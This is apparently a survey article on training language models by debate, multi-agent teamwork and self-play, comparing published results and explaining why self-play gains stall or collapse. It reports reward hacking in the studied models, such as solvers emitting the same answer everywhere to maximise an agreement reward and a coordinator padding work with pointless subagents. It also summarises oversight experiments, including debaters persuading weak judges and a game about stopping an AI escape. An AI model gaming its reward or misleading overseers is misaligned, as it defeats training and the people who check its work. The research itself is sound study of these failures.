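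Another experiment in the DeepMind paper bears on the original assumption about lies. The researchers used the known answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge that a correct solution was right or that an incorrect one was wrong. The critic improved slowly, even though a critic trained only to classify solutions learned to do so accurately. Recognising an error was therefore much easier than convincing this judge of it.

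It is less clear whether the critic has to learn alongside the solver. In preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. But Kenton, Janzer and colleagues cite another group's experiment in which optimising the critic added little when training was imitated by selecting the best of many attempts. Similarly, in programming, training the proposer as well as the solver often made little difference.

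In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models to play a related game between a prover and an estimator, using questions about long texts. They report that the incentives went wrong even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

Most of these judges are small models used in place of people, who may respond differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 paper with human and AI judges, suggests that tests with AI judges could underestimate how well debate works. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) suggests the opposite. Its experiment kept the evidence and conclusion of each speech fixed and changed only how the speaker connected them, so any effect on the verdict comes from presentation.

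### How large a gap can oversight bridge?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between the two sides. It covered debate and three other games: finding a hidden killer, spotting malicious code, and preventing an AI from escaping in a simulated story. The models were given instructions for the games but weren't trained on them.

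Each model received two ratings per game on the Elo scale that Jones used for Hex, one as the overseer and one as the opponent. If these ratings are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Engels and colleagues then related each rating to the model's general ability *g*, measured by its rating on a public chatbot leaderboard:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

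Below a general ability of $g_1$, a model is too weak to play, and above $g_2$ it cannot improve further, as with perfect play in tic-tac-toe. Between these levels, a model gains α game points for each point of general ability. In debates about common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat.

Engels and colleagues find this promising because stronger debaters did not fool the judge more often. But it also gives little evidence that stronger debaters would make a weak judge more accurate. They used these fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the strongest model were 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability. The estimate allowed for a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger model. It was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other games. Debate's figure is much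 higher only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while an overseer who acts at random almost never wins the other games.

### Small gains and an untested hope

The gains from training are much smaller than the original argument might suggest. Irving and colleagues described judges settling questions far beyond their own ability, and revealing pixels improved their classifier's accuracy by almost 30 points. Training language models to debate improved a judge's accuracy by 4 points in one experiment and a solver's peak accuracy by about 2 in another. Irving and colleagues expected gains but never said how large they would be.

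Neither experiment tests the full idea, though. In theory, debate becomes powerful when repeated exchanges narrow a large disagreement to something the judge can check. Ten exchanges could settle a disagreement about how many primes there are up to 1,024, but the debates in these experiments had at most three turns. Irving and colleagues' original game also let both debaters choose their answers, so two honest debaters could agree. Arnesen and colleagues assigned one debater the wrong answer, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues rewarded the critic for attacking every solution, right or wrong. Neither experiment made honesty the best strategy for both players, so the critics' dishonesty does not show that honesty would fail in the original game.

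## What does training several models as a team add?

Models trained as a team share a reward instead of competing for a judge's verdict, as debaters do. The hard part is therefore working out how much each model contributed to that reward.

### Which member earned the reward?

Suppose a writer drafts a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic comments on it, and a reviser gives the final answer. When the writer's drafts are terse, 60% of them are right, but the other two correct only one wrong draft in ten, so the team is right 64% of the time. When the writer sets out every step, only 50% of its drafts are right, but the critic can see where a wrong draft fails. The team then corrects six wrong drafts in ten and is right 80% of the time.

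Training makes the writer terse when its reward depends on its own draft, but leads it to show its steps when the reward depends on the final answer.

Rewarding every model for the final answer also makes any single result a poor guide to what each model should change. A critic that approves every draft gets full reward whenever the writer is right, and the writer of a good draft gets nothing if the reviser spoils it. This luck averages out only over many problems.

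Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *MALT*, reduce the noise by trying alternatives at every stage. The writer produces three drafts, the critic comments on each draft three times, and the reviser answers each comment three times, which gives 27 final answers. A revision is worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the values pass backwards as averages:

$$V(\text{critique}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum V(\text{revision}), \qquad V(\text{draft}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum V(\text{critique})$$

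A draft with an arithmetic error might get three critiques, each followed by three revisions. One critique points out the error and all three revisions are right, so its value is 1. Another approves the draft and all three revisions are wrong, so its value is 0. The third is vague and leads to one right revision, so its value is 1/3. The draft's value is the average, 0.44. MALT counts only drafts above 0.5 as good, so the writer doesn't train on this one, while the critic learns to prefer the first critique to the other two. If the team had tried only the path through the first critique and rewarded every model, training would have reinforced the error.

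Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, reward influence directly. Their agents all answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again, and a trained verifier scores every answer. An agent's reward in turn *t* is

$$R_t = \frac{v_t + \sum_{t'>t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,\bar v_{t'}}{\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}}$$

where $v_t$ is the score of its own answer, $\bar v_{t'}$ is the average score of everyone's answers in a later turn, and γ makes later turns count for less. With γ = 1, an answer that scores only 0.2 but is followed by answers averaging 0.8 earns 0.5. A wrong answer that contains a useful idea can therefore pay.

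Park and colleagues changed agents' behaviour by adding a bonus for joining a correct majority and a penalty for leaving one. The rate at which agents gave up a right answer that most of the others shared fell from 5.3% to 2.7%, but agents did not become more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the majority's right one.

Park and colleagues also give a reason to train the members together. In their simplest model, an agent can work alone for a payoff of $R_{\text{ind}}$ or contribute a partial idea for a smaller payoff, $R_{\text{col}}$. If its partner contributes too, they solve the problem and each gets $R_{\text{syn}}$ in the next turn. When the partner contributes with probability π, contributing is worthwhile if

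$$\pi\,(R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{ind}}) \ge R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}$$

With payoffs of 0.6 for working alone, 0.4 for contributing and 1 for a joint solution, the partner has to contribute at least half the time. An agent trained with a fixed, unhelpful partner will learn to work alone.

In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) split the work between a planner and an executor, and trained each in turn while keeping the other frozen. They gave the two aligned rewards, but under some reward settings the models unexpectedly swapped roles.

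### Keeping the members different

Models working as a team gain little from checking each other's answers if they all make the same mistakes. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model separately. Three copies acted as writers and answered 500 problems. Other copies acted as critics, discussing and revising the answers, and the majority answer was treated as correct without any outside check. Each writer then trained only on its own first answers that matched the majority, so that the writers could develop different approaches. The critics trained on discussions that ended at the majority answer, including some that had started from a wrong one.

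A single model trained on such data peaked after one round and then got worse, but the separately trained copies kept improving for five rounds on MATH, a set of competition problems. Phi-3, a 4-billion-parameter model, went from 58.8% after the first round to 66.0% after the fifth, and Mistral-7B went from 22.5% to 28.2%. The copies' answers also stayed varied, while the single model's became more alike.

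*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two models that differ from the start, with separate parameters and usually different developers. Each model earns a reward when its answer matches the other's most common answer to the same question. R-Zero's solver, by contrast, used its own most common answer as the label.

The theory behind Co-RL simplifies each question to one right and one wrong answer. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the models' chances of being right, training changes them at the rates

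$$\dot p_A = q(p_A)\,\phi(p_B), \qquad \dot p_B = q(p_B)\,\phi(p_A)$$

Here *q* is always positive, and φ is positive when the marker is right more than half the time and negative when it is right less than half the time. So A becomes more accurate when B's vote is usually right. If $p_A + p_B$ is exactly 1, the two changes cancel and the sum stays at 1. If the sum starts above 1, both models end up always right, and if it starts below 1, both end up always wrong.

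Suppose model A is right 70% of the time on a question and model B 40%. The sum is 1.1, which is above 1, so both learn the right answer, whereas B would have settled on the wrong one if it had trained on its own vote. But if B is right only 20% of the time, the sum is 0.9, which is below 1, and both learn the wrong answer, which A would have avoided alone. Yang and colleagues emphasise the first case, but the theorem also implies the second. The simplified theory leaves out that real wrong answers are spread across several alternatives, so the right one can win a vote with less than half the answers.

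In the experiments, the rescues seem to have outnumbered the losses. Yang and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MATH problems without giving them the answers. In the full version of the method, one model in each pair saw rephrased questions. Average scores on seven text benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science rose by 3.0 to 7.9 points. They were 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than the scores from the best method that rewards a single model without using known answers.

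They also beat ordinary training on the known answers, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. This is odd, because a partner's vote can't be more accurate than the known answer. The rephrased questions may have helped, or the comparison run may not have been fully tuned.

Yang and colleagues tested the claim about variety by measuring how often the two markers' majority answers agreed by the end of training.

| Arrangement | Agreement between the two votes |
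|---|---|
| One model marks itself | 100% |
| Separately trained models from the same family | 79.8% |
| Models from different families | 68.4% |
| Different families, one with rephrased questions | 60.4% |

Across 12 runs, gains over self-marking were larger when agreement was lower (a correlation of 0.88). A direct comparison also suggests that models from different families share fewer errors. Before training, two sets of answers from Qwen2.5-7B had the same wrong answer to 5.2% of problems, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the same wrong answer to 1.8%.

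The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 12 runs are three arrangements tried on four models, and the arrangements differ in more than variety. A partner from another family may be better at the task, and rephrasing gives one model new text to learn from. Comparing different partners for the same learner is more informative. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.9% when it marked itself, 57.4% with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B as its partner, and 58.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. Both partners started out weaker than Qwen2.5-7B and at similar levels to each other, so most of the benefit came from having a separate partner, and less than a point came from the change of family. When Qwen2.5-3B marked Qwen2.5-7B but was not trained itself, the score was 55.8%, so training both models helped.

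### Does the team still win when a single model gets the same compute?

Several attempts at a question usually beat one, even without training, so comparing a trained team with a single answer from an untrained model overstates the benefit of training. In Subramaniam and colleagues' tests on MATH, GPT-3.5 scored 46.8% alone and 55.7% when untrained copies debated. Debate between copies of one fine-tuned model scored 56.8%, and debate between separately fine-tuned copies scored 60.6%. Debate without training therefore produced nearly two thirds of the total gain, and fine-tuning the copies separately added 3.8 points over using copies of one fine-tuned model.

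Each of these scores has a standard error of about two points, so the 3.8-point difference alone could be due to chance. But separate training scored higher in all 12 combinations of four base models and three mathematics tests, which is hard to attribute to chance. It also requires training several models instead of one, and Subramaniam and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes substantially more computation in both training and use.

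MALT's advantage is harder to judge. On MATH, a trained team of three Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct models scored 57.25%, against 54.0% for a single fine-tuned model. Both took a majority vote over three answers, but each of the team's answers required a draft, a critique and a revision, so the team wrote nine texts to the single model's three. Without voting, both scored 52.25%. Motwani and colleagues include one comparison that used similar compute, a three-round debate between three untrained models, which scored 52.0%. With a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the full team raised accuracy in school mathematics from 61.75% to 74.5%, but training only the draft writer to prefer good answers to bad ones raised it to 68.75%.

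| Method | Base model | Test | Untrained | Strongest single-model baseline | Trained team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiagent fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 | MATH | 46.8 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| Multiagent fine-tuning | Phi-3 | MATH | 45.6 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Multiagent fine-tuning | Mistral-7B | MATH | 16.6 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| Multiagent fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B | MATH | 46.8 | 52.4 | 57.4 |
| MALT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 49.5 | 54.0 | 57.25 |
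| Co-RL | Qwen2.5-3B | Seven benchmarks | 42.1 | 47.4 | 49.3 |
| Co-RL | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Seven benchmarks | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 |
| Co-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | Seven benchmarks | 50.4 | 57.9 | 58.3 |
| Co-RL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Seven benchmarks | 44.7 | 47.1 | 47.7 |

Teams trained with multiagent fine-tuning and Co-RL gained 3.0 to 13.8 points over the untrained models, but only 0.4 to 5.0 points over baselines that train a single model. For multiagent fine-tuning, the baseline is one fine-tuned model whose copies debate. For Co-RL, it is the best single-model training of any kind, including training on known answers.

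Yang and colleagues ran the comparison with the most closely matched computing budgets. They trained the same two models separately, each on its own votes, and allowed eight answers per test question in every condition. On three mathematics benchmarks, the stronger model of each pair gained only 0.3 and 2.0 points from training with a partner, while the weaker models gained 10.1 and 3.1. The 10.1 is suspect because Llama-3.2-3B trained on its own votes scored 65.7% on school mathematics in this comparison but 77.9% in the main experiment. When four answers from each model were pooled, the jointly trained pairs still led by 2.0 and 2.6 points.

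MAPoRL shows more clearly that training can improve teamwork itself. Training did not make Phi-3 better at answering school mathematics questions alone. It scored 60.4% to 61.1% afterward, compared with 60.9% before. The gain appeared only in discussion. Park and colleagues trained agents to judge whether one statement follows from another, then tested three of them together on school mathematics. Their majority vote rose from 67.7% in the first turn to 72.0% in the third, while that of untrained agents peaked at 68.8% and then fell to 64.0%. The trained agents' eight-point lead in the third turn is partly due to the untrained agents' decline, and their lead over the untrained agents' best turn is about three points.

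Teamwork was also hard to teach by example. When Park and colleagues trained the model to imitate the best tenth of discussions between models that had not been trained as a team, accuracy in the second and third turns fell by about 11 points.

A later comparison is less favourable to MAPoRL. Yang and colleagues report that it raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's average on seven benchmarks from 56.9% to 58.2%, but a single model trained on its own votes also reached 58.2%.

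As a control for the division of labour, ReMA also trains a single model to write a plan and then the solution in one answer. Wan and colleagues report that, with base models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, separate planners and executors had the highest average scores on mathematics and on judging other models' answers.

### What have developers of large models disclosed?

The clearest public example from industry is Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A coordinator splits up a task and starts other agents, called subagents, to work on the parts in parallel. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot reports up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Moonshot trained the coordinator by reinforcement learning, so the model learns when to start a subagent.

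A coordinator could appear to work in parallel by starting many agents on pointless subtasks. Moonshot therefore used a measure called critical steps, which is meant to distinguish useful parallel work from padding. The problem still matters. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as coordinators, Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time by working in parallel.

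Neither source shows how much the coordinator's training added. The survey notes that outsiders can't reproduce the full training details or the comparisons behind them. Training a coordinator also counts as multi-agent training in the sense used here only if the subagents learn too.

K2.5 is the only industrial system in the survey whose developer explicitly disclosed this kind of training. OpenAI's Codex also runs software agents in parallel, but the survey counts it only as evidence of how a company deploys agents. Running agents together in a product doesn't show that they were trained together. Google DeepMind and DeepSeek-AI have published more about training one role to check another, in the debate and proof experiments described in the previous section.

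### Did anyone expect gains of this size?

The earlier forecasts about self-play included no figure for cooperative teams. Sutskever made his remark about agents varying their approaches in November 2025, ten months after Subramaniam and colleagues reported the benefits of varied answers. The model in MAPoRL predicts that agents trained together will cooperate more than an agent trained with a fixed partner, but it does not predict how much their accuracy will rise.

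Co-RL's theory could have been used to predict the size of the gain from training two models together, but Yang and colleagues tested only its direction, by checking whether more variety goes with larger gains. They describe two imaginary models that are each right 55% of the time but have exactly opposite strengths. Each would end at 50% if trained alone, and both would reach 100% if trained together. The real pairs were far from this case. Before training, exactly one model of each mixed pair was right on about 30% of problems, and the gain over self-marking was around two points. To predict the result for a real pair, a researcher could measure both models' success rates on every question before training, count the questions where the two rates add up to more than one, and publish the predicted score.

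## Why do the gains stop, and can the stopping point be foreseen?

A language model usually gains most from self-play in the first few rounds, then levels off or gets worse. The best-documented example is R-Zero, whose solver trains on its own majority answers. Huang and colleagues published scores for three rounds. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) later reported a five-round run of R-Zero, and *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported a ten-round run.

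| R-Zero's average on seven mathematics benchmarks | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, Huang and colleagues | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | – | – |
| 4B model, Li, He and colleagues | 42.58 | – | – | 49.1 | 42.9 | – |
| 4B model, Li, Huang and colleagues | 46.17 | – | – | 49.10 | – | 34.60 |
| 8B model, Huang and colleagues | 49.18 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 | – | – |
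| 8B model, Li, He and colleagues | 49.18 | – | – | – | 53.1 | – |

The three peaks of about 49 are weaker confirmation than they look. Li, He and colleagues probably copied their scores from Huang and colleagues, because the two sets match to the second decimal. Li, Huang and colleagues measured a higher score for the untrained model, so their gain at the peak is 2.9 points instead of 6.5.

The decline is harder to doubt. After five rounds the smaller model was almost back to its starting score, and after ten it was 11.57 points below it. The larger model fell less and was still well above its starting score after five rounds. R-Zero's first author also worked on the ten-round study, so the negative result doesn't come only from competing researchers.

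### Questions that only look new

R-Zero penalizes near-duplicate questions only within a batch, and it detects them by shared wording. The proposer can therefore repeat questions from earlier rounds, or change a question's story while keeping the reasoning the same. For example, "Ten chickens and rabbits have 28 legs; how many are rabbits?" and "Ten motorcycles and cars have 28 wheels; how many are cars?" look different, but the same two equations solve both, and each answer is 4.

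Li, He and colleagues had GPT-4o compare R-Zero's new questions with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% during training, while the penalty for repetition kept falling. Li, Huang and colleagues found the same narrowing when they sorted 200 training questions from each round by underlying task. The five most common types grew from 17% of the sample in round one to 69% in round five.

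The penalty failed because it depends on cluster size, and the wording-based method split the most common type into 22 clusters. Each copy of a type that fills 30% of a batch should receive a penalty of 0.30, but if the type is split evenly into 22 clusters, each copy receives only about 0.014.

R-Diverse, the remedy from Li, He and colleagues, uses a separate model to turn each question into a short Python program with the names removed. It then compares these programs, including those from all earlier rounds. If $m$ is the similarity to the closest earlier question and $a$ is the average similarity to all of them, the proposer loses

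$$P = \tfrac12\max(0,\; m - 0.5) + \tfrac12\max(0,\; a - 0.25)$$

A question with $m = 0.9$ and $a = 0.35$ loses 0.25, half the maximum reward for being the right difficulty. With this change, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for five rounds and reached 52.59. It reached 49.62 without the memory of earlier rounds and 50.50 without the comparison of programs.

*OCNR* (2026) similarly attributes the decline to the proposer drifting towards problems the solver has already learned. Its method uses the solver's internal representations to detect familiar problems, and reduces the proposer's reward when a problem is too close to earlier ones. The paper reports that this prevents the decline and lets models improve for many more rounds.

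Both remedies helped less when another group tested them. Li, Huang and colleagues compared the best of five rounds for each method, and R-Diverse scored 49.82 and OCNR 49.57, against 49.10 for R-Zero. R-Diverse's lead over R-Zero was 0.7 points, down from 3.5. These researchers designed a competing method, though, and comparing best rounds doesn't show whether either remedy prevents a later fall in scores.

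### Questions with no right answer

Repetition explains a plateau better than it explains a fall below the starting score. Li, Huang and colleagues also found questions with contradictory assumptions or missing conditions, which could do more damage than repetition. They had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, check 200 questions from each round. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five.

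R-Zero's filter made this worse. It keeps questions on which the solver's repeated answers disagree, and in round five only 27.6% of those questions were valid. As the solver improves, it probably answers more of the valid questions consistently, so the filter discards them as too easy, while contradictory questions can continue to produce disagreement.

To test whether invalid questions do harm, the researchers trained the same base model on two versions of a 1,273-question set. Both versions had the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the other. The model trained on the repaired set finished at 49.91, and the one trained on the original set finished at 46.54, barely above its starting score. Some of the difference may come from GPT-5.6-Sol writing better questions, not just from the absence of invalid ones.

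R-Quest first teaches the solver to reply "INVALID" to a flawed question. If the share $u$ of the solver's replies that reject a question is more than half, the proposer earns a negative reward, $\tfrac12 - u$. The system also compares each question with eight others from the batch and withholds the reward if any is of the same type. A question whose type makes up 10% of the batch passes this check about 43% of the time, but the rate falls to 6% for a type that makes up 30%.

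R-Quest stayed above R-Zero's best score in all ten rounds and ended at 51.92. Removing the check for repetition caused a mild decline in later rounds, though the score stayed above the base model's. The score collapsed without the check for validity, so invalid questions seem to contribute more to the fall than repetitive ones. Doubling the number of comparisons to 16 made the questions more varied but lowered the scores, perhaps because practising harder versions of a familiar problem is useful.

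R-Quest prevented the decline, but its scores still levelled off. Its best score in the first five rounds was 51.64, and five more rounds added 0.28 points. It also had outside help at the start, when GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the examples that taught the solver to recognise flawed questions.

### Rewards for agreeing with oneself

By round ten, R-Zero's majority answers were right for only 2% of valid questions, compared with 55% for R-Quest. A solver that trains on its own majority answers can therefore be learning from mostly wrong answers even when the questions are valid.

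Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied this problem without a proposer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on human-written problems with the answers hidden. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the most common one. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well on separate competition problems as one trained with the true answers. On DAPO, the largest and hardest set, it at first improved as fast as the model trained with the true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while the other model kept improving slowly.

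The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximizes the reward, since a solver whose answers agree 70% of the time receives 0.7 on average, while one that always answers "1" receives 1.

Collapse depended on how many problems the model trained on. When Shafayat and colleagues used only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon gave the same answer every time it attempted a given problem. Identical answers earn identical rewards, so no training signal remained and accuracy stayed high. They suspect that a large set keeps pushing the model towards consistency on new problems, until giving every problem the same answer becomes the easiest way to be consistent.

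Two changes prevented or delayed the collapse. Using fixed majority answers from the original model gave similar accuracy without the instability. Training only on the easiest third of DAPO kept the model improving through three passes over the data. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that encouraging varied answers can keep more correct answers among the samples, but doesn't show how to correct a wrong majority or repair a collapsed model.

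### A filter that mattered more than the reward

If a bad reward causes collapse, a better reward should prevent it. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested this with a loop based on Absolute Zero. One 4-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs and predicted their outputs. The researchers varied three things:

- **The solver's reward.** It earned a reward either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its other answers. Under the agreement rule, if 12 of 16 answers match, each of those earns 0.75 and an answer that matches no other earns 0.06.
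- **The proposer's reward.** It earned more when the solver failed, and the system judged failure either by Python's output or by the output the proposer itself had claimed.
- **The filter.** When it was on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. When it was off, almost anything readable got in.

They ran seven of the eight combinations, first in Python and then in a small artificial language. The model's accuracy before training was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language.

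| Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
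| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the filter mattered more than access to true answers. A solver that never saw a true answer did almost as well as one that did, as long as the filter was used, but even a solver whose answers Python itself marked collapsed without it.

The artificial language helps explain why. It has 15 operations on whole numbers, such as adding two numbers or taking the larger, and a valid expression has exactly one answer. But a Python program that prints an unordered set of words may list them in a different order each time it runs, so marking the solver against one of those orders teaches it nothing. Without the filter, the pool filled up with ambiguous programs like this. In the artificial language, which rules them out, solvers marked by the true output stayed near their starting accuracy.

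Solvers rewarded for agreement got worse in both languages. They had learned to agree on wrong answers. This is easiest when a task is ambiguous, so the worst tasks could bring the highest rewards. In Python, the agreement reward exceeded the solver's true accuracy by almost 1.0, the maximum possible, within about 200 steps.

Ambiguous tasks would stop a solver graded by Python from learning, but they don't obviously explain why its accuracy fell from 0.14 to nearly zero. The smaller differences between scores in the artificial language are uncertain because each score comes from 150 test expressions and has a standard error of about 0.04.

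### Why did a better-informed proposer make things worse?

Without the filter, and with the solver rewarded only for agreement, the Python run collapsed faster when the proposer knew the true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the proposer concentrating on clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's answers converge most easily.

The evidence for this paradox is a difference in speed between two runs that both ended near zero. In the artificial language, the run with the better-informed proposer finished with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18, so the paradox may be specific to the Python task or to those two runs. The better-informed proposer did no harm when the filter was on.

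### How loose can the filter be?

In the version where neither role saw the true outputs, Pu and colleagues then let the filter admit a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the programs that failed its check. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the average gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate output-prediction tasks fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was 0.651 at $\varepsilon = 0.20$ and 0.004 at $\varepsilon = 0.40$.

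A developer who watched only a broader average over several kinds of task would have missed this loss of the skill that the model was practising. At $\varepsilon = 0.40$ the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at $\varepsilon = 0.70$.

Existing theory would not have predicted where the collapse came. For training on a fixed set of tasks with an unreliable verifier, Pu and colleagues cite a proof that learning turns harmful when

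$$J = \text{share of good cases accepted} - \text{share of bad cases accepted} < 0$$

The filter accepts every good program and a share $\varepsilon$ of the bad ones, so $J = 1 - \varepsilon$, which is never negative. The collapse came at $J = 0.6$. The proof covers fixed tasks, so it does not account for how a bad task in self-play can also change what the proposer writes next.

The exact thresholds may not be reliable either. In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but by step 450 it was 0.420, compared with 0.674 in the strict run. The run with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ from the start averaged 0.668 late in training. It's strange that letting in bad tasks later, and therefore fewer of them, did more damage, so chance differences between runs may be large.

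Gains stopped even with a strict filter. Fully grounded training improved quickly for about 160 steps, continued to improve more slowly from old tasks until about step 440, and then stagnated. In the strict run without access to the true outputs, fewer than 1% of the tasks proposed late in training entered the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute the stagnation to the proposer's limited ability to find new problems of suitable difficulty, and suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

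### More data without more to learn

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for the plateau. A loop can produce new data forever without producing anything new to learn. Random digits, for example, contain a lot of information but no pattern a model could reuse, and a program that returns its input unchanged has a pattern the model already knows.

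To measure what lies in between, they train a model on the data and add up how much its predictions improve:

$$S \approx \sum_i \left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(z_i)}\right]$$

$P_i(z_i)$ is the probability the model gave token $z_i$ before training on it, and $P_M(z_i)$ is the probability it gave after all the training. A token whose probability rises from 1/8 to 1/2 adds 2 bits to the measure. Program-writing tasks scored much higher than tasks that involved predicting an output or finding an input, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that Absolute Zero did worse without program-writing tasks.

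Liu, Qi and colleagues ran Absolute Zero's training on a 3-billion-parameter model for nine rounds. The solver's reward for finding inputs rose from 0.147 to 0.941, but the learnable information in those tasks was about 49,000 bits in both the first round and the last. The reward was therefore a misleading measure of how much the solver could still learn from the tasks.

In between, though, the measure for program-writing tasks was about 76,000 bits in five of the rounds and between 459,000 and 474,000 in the other four. The method trains for several passes and reports the value from the pass with the best combined score, so a change in which pass is selected could cause these jumps. Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is new, isn't yet widely validated and can't replace tests of accuracy. Their argument for bringing in outside information is plausible, and SPICE's gains from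 documents support it, but this experiment adds little evidence.

### Does the gap between checking and solving predict the ceiling?

A model can teach itself only while it judges answers better than it produces them. Shafayat and colleagues take this idea from Song and colleagues, who call the difference the generation–verification gap. When the model checks itself by voting, the gap is easy to calculate. Suppose each answer to a question is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative. For a vote among five answers, the gap is

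$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k} - p$$

If $p$ is 0.6, the vote is right 68% of the time, so the gap is 8 points and training on the vote helps. If $p$ is 0.99, the gap is 1 point and there is little left to gain. If $p$ is 0.4, the gap is −8 points, and training on the vote makes the model worse.

In this simplified case, the ceiling is known before training starts. The trained model ends up answering a question correctly only if $p$ is above one half, so its final score is the share of questions on which the original model's majority answer is correct. With six questions at $p = 0.6$ and four at $p = 0.3$, the model starts at 48% and ends at 60%, however long it trains.

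Shafayat and colleagues' results roughly fit this explanation. Training on votes taken once from the original model worked about as well as training on votes updated throughout, which suggests that most of the useful information was there at the start. But when they trained on test problems without the answers, the trained model's vote became slightly more accurate than the original's. Learning from one problem must have helped with others, so the accuracy of the original model's vote is only an approximate ceiling.

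The ceiling can also be estimated from early scores, if each round closes the same fraction of the remaining distance. With a starting score $s_0$ and gains of $g_1$ and $g_2$ in the first two rounds, the final level would be

$$s_\infty = s_0 + \frac{g_1^2}{g_1 - g_2}$$

The smaller model in Huang and colleagues' R-Zero first gained 5.48 points and then 0.38, which gives an estimated ceiling of 48.5. Its score peaked close to that, at 49.07 in round three, but fell to 42.9 by round five. For the larger model, the estimate is 53.9, between its scores of 54.69 in round three and 53.1 in round five. The formula can predict roughly where the gains will stop but not a collapse, because a curve that rises toward a ceiling never falls.

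### Warning signs before a collapse

In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the model's reward for agreement and a measure of how far its output had drifted from the original model's both jumped suddenly. This happened just as accuracy began to fall, so the jumps are more useful for detecting the decline than for predicting it. The researchers could still have stopped training in time by testing the model on labelled problems. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, and 1% of the DAPO dataset, or about 170 problems, was enough to find that step.

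Pu and colleagues' gap between reward and true accuracy is sensitive to a small leak. It appeared at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, while the collapse came only at 0.40. The gap could be an earlier warning, but these figures come from separate runs with different filters, so they don't show that it opens well before accuracy falls within one run. The run with the delayed leak is a reason for caution, because its accuracy looked normal for 250 steps after the filter was loosened.

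The clearest early sign of trouble in R-Zero was the accuracy of its labels, which fell from 79% to 63% over the first three rounds while the model's test scores were still rising. Continuing that decline in a straight line gives about 7% by round ten, and Li, Huang and colleagues later measured 2%. The match is partly luck, because they used a different judge and counted only valid questions, and the same line would fall below zero in round eleven. Still, the decline was good reason in 2025 to expect trouble, though it was not enough to predict that the scores would peak in round three.

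## Do the gains follow a smooth curve as compute grows?

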